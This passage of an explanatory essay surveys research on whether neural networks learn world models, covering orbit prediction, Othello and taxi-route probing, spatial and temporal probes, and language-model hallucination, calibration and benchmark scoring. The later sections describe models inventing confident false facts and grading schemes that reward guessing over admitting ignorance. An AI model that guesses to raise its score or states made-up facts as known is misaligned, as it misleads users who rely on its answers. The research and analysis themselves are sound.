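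The new networks represented either Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force, depending on how many past positions they took as input. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both. For the ellipse, they probed for its length, its width, and a vector giving the direction and degree of its elongation, equivalent to $e_x$ and $e_y$ above. For the force, they probed for its strength and its two components.

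| Past positions the network can see | $R^2$ for the ellipse | $R^2$ for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

These differences are larger than they look, because an $R^2$ of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variation unexplained and 0.999 leaves only 0.1%. The result also makes sense, because a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse through them. Two positions are too few to do this reliably, but they are enough for Newton's method.

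The network that used more past points also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from the latest two. Training that rewards only accurate prediction therefore need not favour Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses, and in this case it favoured the ellipses.

### What remains of the first result

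Liu and colleagues don't dispute that the original transformer failed to apply Newton's law. Their experiments support the broader point that a network can predict orbits very well without representing the force accurately. But they undermine the inference that a network that hasn't learned the law of gravity has no world model. In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu compares predicting orbits without the law to catching a ball, which people do without solving Newton's equations. Several world models can fit the same observations, and only a wider range of tasks can distinguish them. Kepler's ellipses, for instance, don't describe chaotic motion.

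The evidence doesn't fully support the post's subtitle, which says that transformers learn Kepler's laws. Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in networks they trained themselves, without bins. For the original transformer, they showed only that its map was poor. Its failures on the inductive bias probe are also hard to explain if it was simply using ellipses. Two orbits with nearly the same position and velocity around the same star usually have nearly the same ellipse, yet the transformer often gave them different predictions.

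It is also unclear how much the network that saw only two positions at a time understands about gravity. Every planet in its training data orbited a star of the same mass, so the network only had to learn how acceleration depends on position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied tenfold, and two positions would not have been enough to tell how strongly it pulled. Liu and colleagues' linear probes show that the force can be read from the network's activity, but not whether the network would apply it to a new task, as Vafa and colleagues required.

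Vafa and colleagues note that in 2023 Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data. That earlier success depended on building much more physics into the network, whose design included Newton's laws of motion.

### Better forecasts with worse forces

Christou, Kar and colleagues repeated the force test on a similar transformer and several modified versions in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026). They kept the 7,000 bins and nearly the same network size, but trained on only 100,000 solar systems, each with one planet. They then fine-tuned each version on 25 true forces per orbit and measured how closely its predicted forces matched the true direction. A score of 1 means exactly the right direction, and 0 means a right angle to it on average.

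| Version | Forecast error (squared distance) | Force direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Also trained to predict angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Predicts motion relative to the star | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative motion, plus a component that compares pairs of bodies | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Relative motion, plus training on how its internal activity changes over time | 0.14 | 0.54 |

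The unmodified transformer again did poorly on forces, which supports the original finding. The best forecaster had less than a tenth of the unmodified transformer's forecast error, but its force directions were even further off. Adding the true forces to the original training didn't help either, and gave a direction score of 0.28.

The exact ranking may not hold up, because the force scores come from a single training run of each version. The test was also demanding, using stars about a hundred times heavier than any in the training data. Still, forecasting accuracy was clearly a bad guide to which version would learn forces most easily. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, also found that some systems trained to control pendulums and other simple machines performed well even though their internal predictions of the motion were inaccurate.

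The result was more encouraging for a simpler physical system, an oscillator such as a weight on a spring. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on the motion of such an oscillator. Researchers found that it used the matrix exponential, a standard mathematical tool, to calculate the oscillator's later position and velocity from its present ones. They tested for causation as well as correlation, so the evidence that the network used this method is stronger than a linear probe alone could provide.

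## Board games and street maps inside a network

A representation counts as a world model only if the network uses it to produce its answers. A linear probe can show that a network's activity contains certain information, but researchers have to change the activity and see what happens to the output to find out whether the network uses that information. Board games suit such experiments because a short program can compute the true position after every move.

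### Linear probes and interventions

At each layer, a transformer turns each token into a list of numbers. In the Othello network described below, this list, $h$, has 512 entries. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the list shows that a certain square is empty, black or white. A linear probe computes a score for each possibility $k$:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Each score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers plus a constant, and the probe's answer is the option with the highest score. The researcher fits the weights on some games and tests the probe on others, without changing the network.

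A probe's high accuracy can be misleading because the probe may have learned the task itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorizing which word goes with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which assign each word a random label. If the probe learns the random labels just as well, its accuracy on the real ones reveals little about the network.

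The network may also contain information that it never uses. For example, a probe could probably read the length of a sentence from the activity of a translation system even if no part of the translation depended on it. Researchers can test for this with an intervention. They edit the activity so that the probe gives a different answer, or remove the pattern the probe relies on, and then let the network finish its calculation. If the output changes to match the edit, the network was using that information.

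### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, and the network learned to predict the next square. The researchers did not give it the rules or a picture of the board.

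After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization alone does not explain this. A second network, trained on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on games it had not been trained on.

The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but not the colours of the discs, which can change many times. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which is itself a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on the untrained network, so the low error rate can't come only from the probe working out the board from the moves. Training must have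 made the board much easier to read.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then edited the network's activity in 1,000 positions to change the probe's output for one square. If the network used this representation, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Compared with those moves, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even on boards that no legal game could produce, where the network could not have memorized the right moves. Its predictions for those boards averaged 0.06 errors.

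A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works after all if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour. This distinction matters because the network predicts moves for both players. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so a probe for black discs would have to reverse its weights after every move, which a linear probe can't do. Probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for probes for colour.

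This also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the list of numbers for "mine" to the network's activity to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own. The edit left 0.10 errors per position.

From about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, so it cannot always have worked out the board first. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and a move to any of them is more likely to be legal. But edits to the network's internal board still changed its predictions correctly in these positions, so it seems to use the board alongside these rules.

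Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report the same finding across several model designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

### Boards that allow the same moves

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports less encouraging results from applying the inductive bias probe to Othello. The new task was to predict random labels for boards. The researchers tested five types of network, and all five predicted legal moves about 90% of the time or better.

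The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training before the new task scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello therefore did not make the transformer generalize from the board, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart.

All five types of network were more likely to give two different boards the same prediction if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. For example, the network can get the colour of a disc in a crowded corner wrong without changing which moves are legal. The researchers describe the network as recovering "enough of" the board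 to list the legal moves.

This is consistent with the editing experiments, which tested whether the network uses the board for the task it was trained on, while the inductive bias probe tests what the network carries over to a new task. A probe that is 99.6% accurate per square would get the whole board right in only about 77% of positions, if its errors on the 64 squares were independent.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

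A network may produce correct answers by combining many rules that each apply to a limited range of cases. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that a 2024 analysis of an Othello network found such a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models, including Llama 3 8B, also use a bag of heuristics to do arithmetic.

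One example is the prompt "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, one artificial neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Several such neurons together can give the answer, though none does alone. For illustration, if a second neuron raised the probability of numbers ending in 8 and a third did the same for numbers between 140 and 165, 158 would be the only number raised by all three.

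Nikankin and colleagues found such neurons by swapping in activity from a different sum, one component at a time, and measuring how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to do the arithmetic. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules of this kind. The rules are neither memorized sums nor the column-by-column method taught in school.

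A network that uses local rules can still have a world model, because the rules can operate on a representation of the board. In Othello, a rule might say that a move is legal if the next square holds an opponent's disc and the one beyond it holds the player's own. A network could apply hundreds of rules like this to the board representation that Nanda and colleagues found. However, the rules may not cover every case, and ordinary tests may miss the gaps.

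### A taxi model with an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for such gaps in transformers trained on directions around Manhattan. Their data came from real taxi rides, and they wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. The third had by far the most data, 91 million routes to the first network's 2.9 million.

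The usual measures suggested that all three networks had learned the streets. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from their activity at least 91% of the time. The first network found the shortest route on 97% of journeys not in its training data.

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect 4 in which the board is 1,000 rows high and play continues until every column is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

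Their own tests cover longer continuations. A hypothetical town has a single square block with a two-way street along each side. A taxi starts at the northwest corner.

| Route so far | Corner reached | Legal next directions |
|---|---|---|
| East | Northeast | South, west |
| South | Southwest | North, east |
| East, south | Southeast | North, west |
| South, east | Southeast | North, west |

The compression test checks whether a network treats routes as equivalent when they end in the same place. The last two routes both end at the southeast corner, so the same continuations are legal after both. A network fails if it allows "north, then west" after the first route but not the second.

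The distinction test checks whether a network can tell different places apart. The taxi can go south after the first route but not after the second. A network that allowed every direction everywhere would pass the compression test but fail this one. Many Manhattan intersections have the same legal turns, so distinguishing two of them can require a continuation several turns long.

Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. They also tested how well the networks handled detours by sometimes replacing a network's turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination, then letting the network continue.

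| Network trained on | Same place treated alike | Different places kept apart | Valid routes, no detours | Detour chance of 1% per turn | Detour chance of 10% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The first network's training routes average about 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect at most about a third of routes. The share of valid routes fell by nearly that much, which suggests that the network rarely recovered from even one detour.

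Training only on shortest routes does not teach a network to give a legal but roundabout turn a probability above 1%. The shortest-route network's low score for keeping places apart may therefore reflect its training routes as well as gaps in what it learned about the streets. The network trained on random walks is a fairer test. It kept different places apart almost perfectly, but half the time it still treated two routes to the same place differently.

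Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map implied by this third network's routes. Their program started with the real intersections and streets, and added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The resulting map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. For comparison, the researchers also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's own error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just occasional slips.

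Yet 97% of the routes from the network with this impossible map were valid, even with a 50% chance of a detour at every turn. The reconstructed map may also make the network look more orderly than it is, since the network need not contain any single map.

Training data made a similar difference in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues applied the two tests to the original Othello networks, the one trained on random games did well on both. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained another on about 112,000 championship games. It did poorly on both tests and failed immediately when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. Good players avoid most legal positions, so championship games leave out much of what a network would need to learn the rules.

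Changing the training task may help as well. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several steps ahead. This made the networks' activity for different routes to the same place more alike, but it could also create illegal shortcuts. For example, a small model trained on the routes A–C–E and B–D–E strengthened a nonexistent link from A to D, because C and D both led to E. Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict its own later activity. On the taxi data, their method made networks more robust to disturbances.

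### Places and dates in language models

Othello and taxi networks each learn from only one kind of sequence, which obeys strict rules. Language models learn from text about almost everything, so they might represent the world more fully or less consistently. Vafa and colleagues tried their compression test on puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time.

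In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world inside the Llama-2 models. They ran nearly 40,000 place names through each model and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from its activity. For the largest model, the probe had an $R^2$ of 0.91 on places it had not been trained on, but only 0.36 on locations within New York City. A similar probe predicted the years historical figures died, with an $R^2$ of 0.84.

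Gurnee and Tegmark noted that their probe could succeed even if the model represented only which country a place is in, because the probe could itself learn where each country lies. To test this, they trained the probe with one country left out at a time. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the average error for places in the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put these places in roughly the right direction but not at the right location, which Gurnee and Tegmark treated as weak evidence for a real map. They also found individual neurons whose activity followed location or date.

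Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probing with static word vectors, a much simpler representation that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on which other words tend to appear near it. These vectors predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, while Llama-2-7B reached about 0.87. Some of the clues were very indirect. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and names of places further west were closer to the names of American universities.

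Most of Llama's advantage came from putting places in the right country. A predictor given only the country would have scored 0.96, better than Llama. Within countries, the correlation between Llama's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35, though that was well above the 0.06 for one set of word vectors. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't distinguish a map from associations between words.

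That conclusion seems right, but knowing a town's country is still knowledge about the world. Llama was also much more precise than the simpler representations. For places with their own Wikipedia article, its median error was 758 kilometres, compared with 2,448 for static vectors built from those articles.

### Editing "above" and "below"

Evidence that a language model uses a spatial representation has to come from interventions, as it did with Othello. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes read the relation from the model's activity almost perfectly. The researchers then added the pattern for a different relation to that activity and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added relation in 74% of cases. Editing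 worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind".

The test counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word, so the edit could have made the model more likely to output "above" without changing any representation of where the cup was. A stronger test would use a question about something that follows from the position, such as which object a falling ball would hit first.

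After reducing the model's activity to the few dimensions in which the relations differed most, Tehenan and colleagues also found that the pattern for "above and right" was close to the sum of the patterns for "above" and "right", at an average angle of 6 degrees. In the model's full activity, such angles averaged 67 degrees, where 90 would mean the two were unrelated. The additive pattern therefore describes only a small part of what the model represents.

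### Language models as simulators

A world model should also predict what happens after an action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in five text-based environments, including household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. They gave a language model the interaction so far and the next action, and it had to produce the environment's exact response. With three examples in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77% of the time in the household tasks and 73% in the science experiments, but only 57% in online shopping.

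Fine-tuning on recorded interactions made much smaller models more accurate. A version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters reached 99.9% on the household tasks and 79% in the shop. Small errors could still have built up over a long task, so the researchers had AI agents carry out whole tasks inside the simulation and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as when the agents worked in the real environment from the start. In the shop, the figure was 67%, because search results there vary so much.

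These results describe the models' outputs, so they don't show how the models keep track of a household or a shop. In the household and science tasks, the fine-tuned models also had a full description of the starting state, which made the tasks easier than if the models had to infer it.

### Whether language models use what they represent

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) suggests that information can be easy to read from a language model and still have little effect on its answers. Linear methods could recover the links between concepts and their broader categories in all four models tested. Editing the patterns these methods found often changed the predictions of two Llama models but had only a weak effect on Qwen3 14B. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models represent the car wash constraint without using it.

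How much information researchers find also depends on the method they use to read the network. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Binwen Liu, 2026) tried to track objects through short stories using the activity of Qwen2.5-7B. If Mary picks up a football and walks into the kitchen, the football's new location has to be inferred. A linear probe trained to read each object's location got 42% right. Another method read where the people were and who held each object, accounted for how these change from one sentence to the next, and then applied a fixed rule that an object moves with the person holding it. This method got 98% right.

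The language model's activity was the same in both cases. The high score shows that this activity contains enough information to work out where the football is, but the researcher supplied the rule that moved the football with Mary. The low score doesn't show that the model lacks such a rule, because the model may represent the location in a form that a linear probe can't read, as the first Othello probes failed to read the colours of the discs. A failed edit is ambiguous for the same reason. The edits to Qwen3 14B may have had little effect because the model doesn't use the links, or because it uses them in a form the researchers' method didn't find.

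## Invented facts and misplaced confidence

A language model can get a physical question wrong because it lacks a fact or because it fails to use one it has. Suppose someone asks for the melting point of an obscure alloy that a single laboratory measured in 1974. If the result never appeared in the model's training text, the model can't recall it and can at best estimate it by reasoning. Or suppose someone asks whether a metal spoon or a wooden spoon is colder after a night in the same drawer. They are equally cold, but the metal feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. A model that answers "the metal spoon" may still correctly explain, when asked, that objects left together reach the same temperature. Many of the car wash errors were also failures to use knowledge the model had.

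Most metallurgists wouldn't know the melting point of an obscure alloy, so a model's not knowing it is no sign of poor reasoning about the world. But a metallurgist would admit this or look it up, whereas a model may make up a precise figure. Researchers call this a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

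### Why producing true statements is harder than recognizing them

Kalai and colleagues start with an easier task than answering questions, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we say that it accepts a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

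$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong, and $|V|$ is the number of possible true statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total frequency in the training text.

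For example, take 100 people whose birthdays appear equally often in the training text. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, which makes 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. Suppose a model has learned 80 of the birthdays and, for each of the other 20 people, spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. It accepts the 80 true statements it has learned and rejects everything else, so it is wrong about 20 of the 100 true statements. Since true statements make up half the test, its error rate is 10%. With $\delta$ at zero, the formula implies that at least $2 \times 0.10 - 100/36{,}400$, or 19.7%, of the birthdays it produces must be false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because a fifth of its statements are about the 20 people and nearly all of those give a wrong date.

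This model could avoid every error by producing only the 80 birthdays it knows. Their total probability would then be 1, although they make up only 80% of the text, so $\delta$ would be 0.2 and the formula would allow an error rate of zero. But the first stage of training penalizes this, because the text also contains the other 20 birthdays, and a model that gives them no probability gets the worst possible score on the training objective. Spreading some probability over the possible dates improves the score, even though most of those dates are false.

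### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a general rule, so a network has to find it in its training text. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues derive a limit from the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, which is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

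where $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose the text contains a billion examples about birthdays, and 20% of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once. The second and third terms are then each about 0.005. If $\delta$ is zero, the model will be wrong at least 19% of the time on questions about a similar mix of people. With only a million examples, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

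Facts that appear only once in the text matter so much, even though a large network could memorize them, because they indicate how many other facts the text leaves out. If one in five of a birdwatcher's sightings is of a species seen only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next bird will be a new species. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Similarly, a text that mentions many people only once probably omits many others whom users will ask about.

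Physical facts are usually less arbitrary than birthdays. A network that has learned how composition affects melting could reasonably estimate the melting point of an alloy it has never encountered, though not the exact value, so the bound would not fully apply. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about the energy released by burning a short ton of coal coke, a fuel used in steelmaking. The correct answer is 24.8 million British thermal units, and the grading scheme treats 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong.

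### Where the proof applies

The bounds describe models that have been through only the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that a program could use a database of answers and a calculator to answer the questions those cover, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, although it would fail as a model of language.

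Many errors have nothing to do with rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one. The word reaches the model as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count without writing them out. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a poor model, meaning one that does not fit the task well. The error is closer to the one about the spoons than to the one about the alloy, because the spelling is available and the model only has to use it.

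*Innovation* (2026) objects that an earlier version of this approach, by Kalai and Vempala, counts as a fact anything that could appear in the source of the training text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This is less of a problem for the 2025 version, which lets researchers choose which statements count as valid and which as erroneous. That version assumes the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, but Kalai and colleagues expect them to make models err more often, so the minimum error rate should still hold.

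A statistical argument also can't identify which part of a network produces a particular false statement. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, look for causes in the networks' design. The two approaches are compatible, because Kalai and colleagues accept that a network's design can add errors beyond the minimum they derive.

### Grading that rewards guessing

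Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a wild guess scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

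Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all 40, gets four right, and scores 64. A developer who compared only these scores would prefer the second model, even though it gave 36 false answers and the first gave none.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this ranking. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, the average score from answering with confidence $p$ is

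$$p - (1-p)k$$

"I don't know" scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if $p > (1-p)k$. To make the break-even point a chosen confidence $t$, we set $p = t$ and solve $t = (1-t)k$, which gives

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%, so at 90% one wrong answer cancels nine right ones. At 75% it should be 3 points, though Kalai and colleagues print 2. With a 1-point penalty, the model that declined 40 questions still scores 60, and the one that guessed scores 64 − 36 = 28.

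Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution. They also want this grading in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others rewarded guessing. Web search supplies many missing facts, but tests that reward guessing still do so when the search finds nothing.

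The calculation is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the hallucination in current models comes from grading. To measure that, someone would have to train similar models under both kinds of grading and compare them. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, and a developer can penalize false answers in its own training regardless of what public tests reward. At least one public ranking has since changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now bases 10% of a model's overall score on how accurately it answers factual questions and 5% on how well it avoids hallucinating on them.

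### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

A model can decline the right questions only if something inside it indicates whether it has learned the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing which patterns of internal activity influence others. They found a group of patterns that favours declining and is active by default. Other patterns, which respond to people and things the model recognizes, suppress this group so that the model can answer.

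This works well when a model that recognizes a name also knows the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that many hallucinations occur when the name is familiar but the model doesn't know the fact. The familiar name switches off the refusal, and the model then has to answer without the fact. Familiarity is a shortcut in the sense used earlier, because the decision to answer depends on whether the model recognizes the name when it should depend on whether the model knows the fact.

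A model may invent a fact when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the detail it was asked for. This may explain what happened when Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, and two named the wrong university. Kalai has written many papers, so models probably recognize his name, but few texts mention the dissertation. Nobody has traced the internal activity behind those answers, so this explanation is a guess. Similarly, a model might recognize the word "bronze" but not know the melting point of a particular bronze, and invent one.

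*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence for the mechanism. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate patterns, only a few of them active at a time. Some of these patterns, including one for well-known athletes, indicate whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. Changing them could make a model refuse questions about people whose details it could recall, or invent details about unfamiliar people when it would otherwise have refused. However, the work covered only small models that are now old.

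### Knowledge that a model holds but doesn't state

In some cases where a model seems not to know a fact, it may know the fact but not state it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues tested this in *Inside-Out* (2025) on three open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured how well different methods ranked these answers. To score a method, they paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated the share of pairs in which it ranked the right answer higher.

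One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The six candidate answers for Gemma were two right ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Ranking method | Top answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the model is to produce the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
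| How likely the model is to call the answer true when asked | Volvo Buses and BMW Group (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe of the model's internal activity | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

With so few candidates, a perfect ranking could be luck, since a random order would be perfect 1 time in 15. The averages are more convincing, because the probe scored higher than both kinds of external method for all three models and all four types of question, with an average relative gap of 40% over the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so models differ widely in how much of their internal knowledge appears in their outputs.

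For 56% of the questions, all of the model's 1,000 answers were wrong. For about 7%, the model never produced the right answer and gave it a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. A probe that just favoured likely answers could not have done this, though its training might have taught it to favour them, because the right answers it learned from were ones the model readily produced.

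Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added to the set the right answers the model had never produced, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Most of the possible gain was unavailable in practice, because the probe can only choose from answers the model produces.

Other researchers have trained probes to judge single statements true or false, and some describe the result as an internal signal of truth. Gekhman and colleagues caution that such a probe may be detecting uncertainty instead. A model could represent "3 July" as a poor guess for a birthday without encoding the real date. They tested whether the right answer ranked above all the wrong ones because that is better evidence of knowledge. But they used another language model to judge which answers were right, and one mistaken label can create or destroy a perfect ranking.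 They also didn't check related facts, such as whether a model that ranks "Volvo Buses" first also represents the B58 as a bus.

A signal of uncertainty would still be useful for deciding when to decline. It just wouldn't provide the missing fact.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that answers only 10% of questions correctly is still perfectly calibrated if it always states 10% confidence.

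Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It states 90% confidence in ten of its answers, of which six are right, and 60% confidence in the other ten, of which five are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives the expected calibration error:

$$\frac{10}{20}\,|0.9 - 0.6| + \frac{10}{20}\,|0.6 - 0.5| = 0.20$$

Some tests instead square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which counts large gaps more heavily. In this example that gives $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.3^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2}$, or about 0.22.

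Models can be well calibrated after the first stage of training and become less so later. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This fits their argument, because the first stage rewards accurate probabilities, whereas later training may reward only the final answer.

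Early results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, were much worse. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in early 2025, leading models got fewer than one question in ten right but usually stated high confidence, and their calibration errors exceeded 70 percentage points. Those models are long out of date. The makers had also chosen questions that leading models got wrong. This favours questions that models get confidently wrong, so the calibration errors were probably larger than they would have been on ordinary questions.

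### AA-Omniscience in late 2026

Jackson and colleagues, who work for the testing company Artificial Analysis, built AA-Omniscience to measure both how much models know and how often they answer wrongly when they could decline. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. Models answer without searching the web or using other tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of responses in these four groups, the two main measures are

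$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which is the penalty Kalai and colleagues set for a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

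Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and released a version with 3,000 questions in October 2026. The table gives hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
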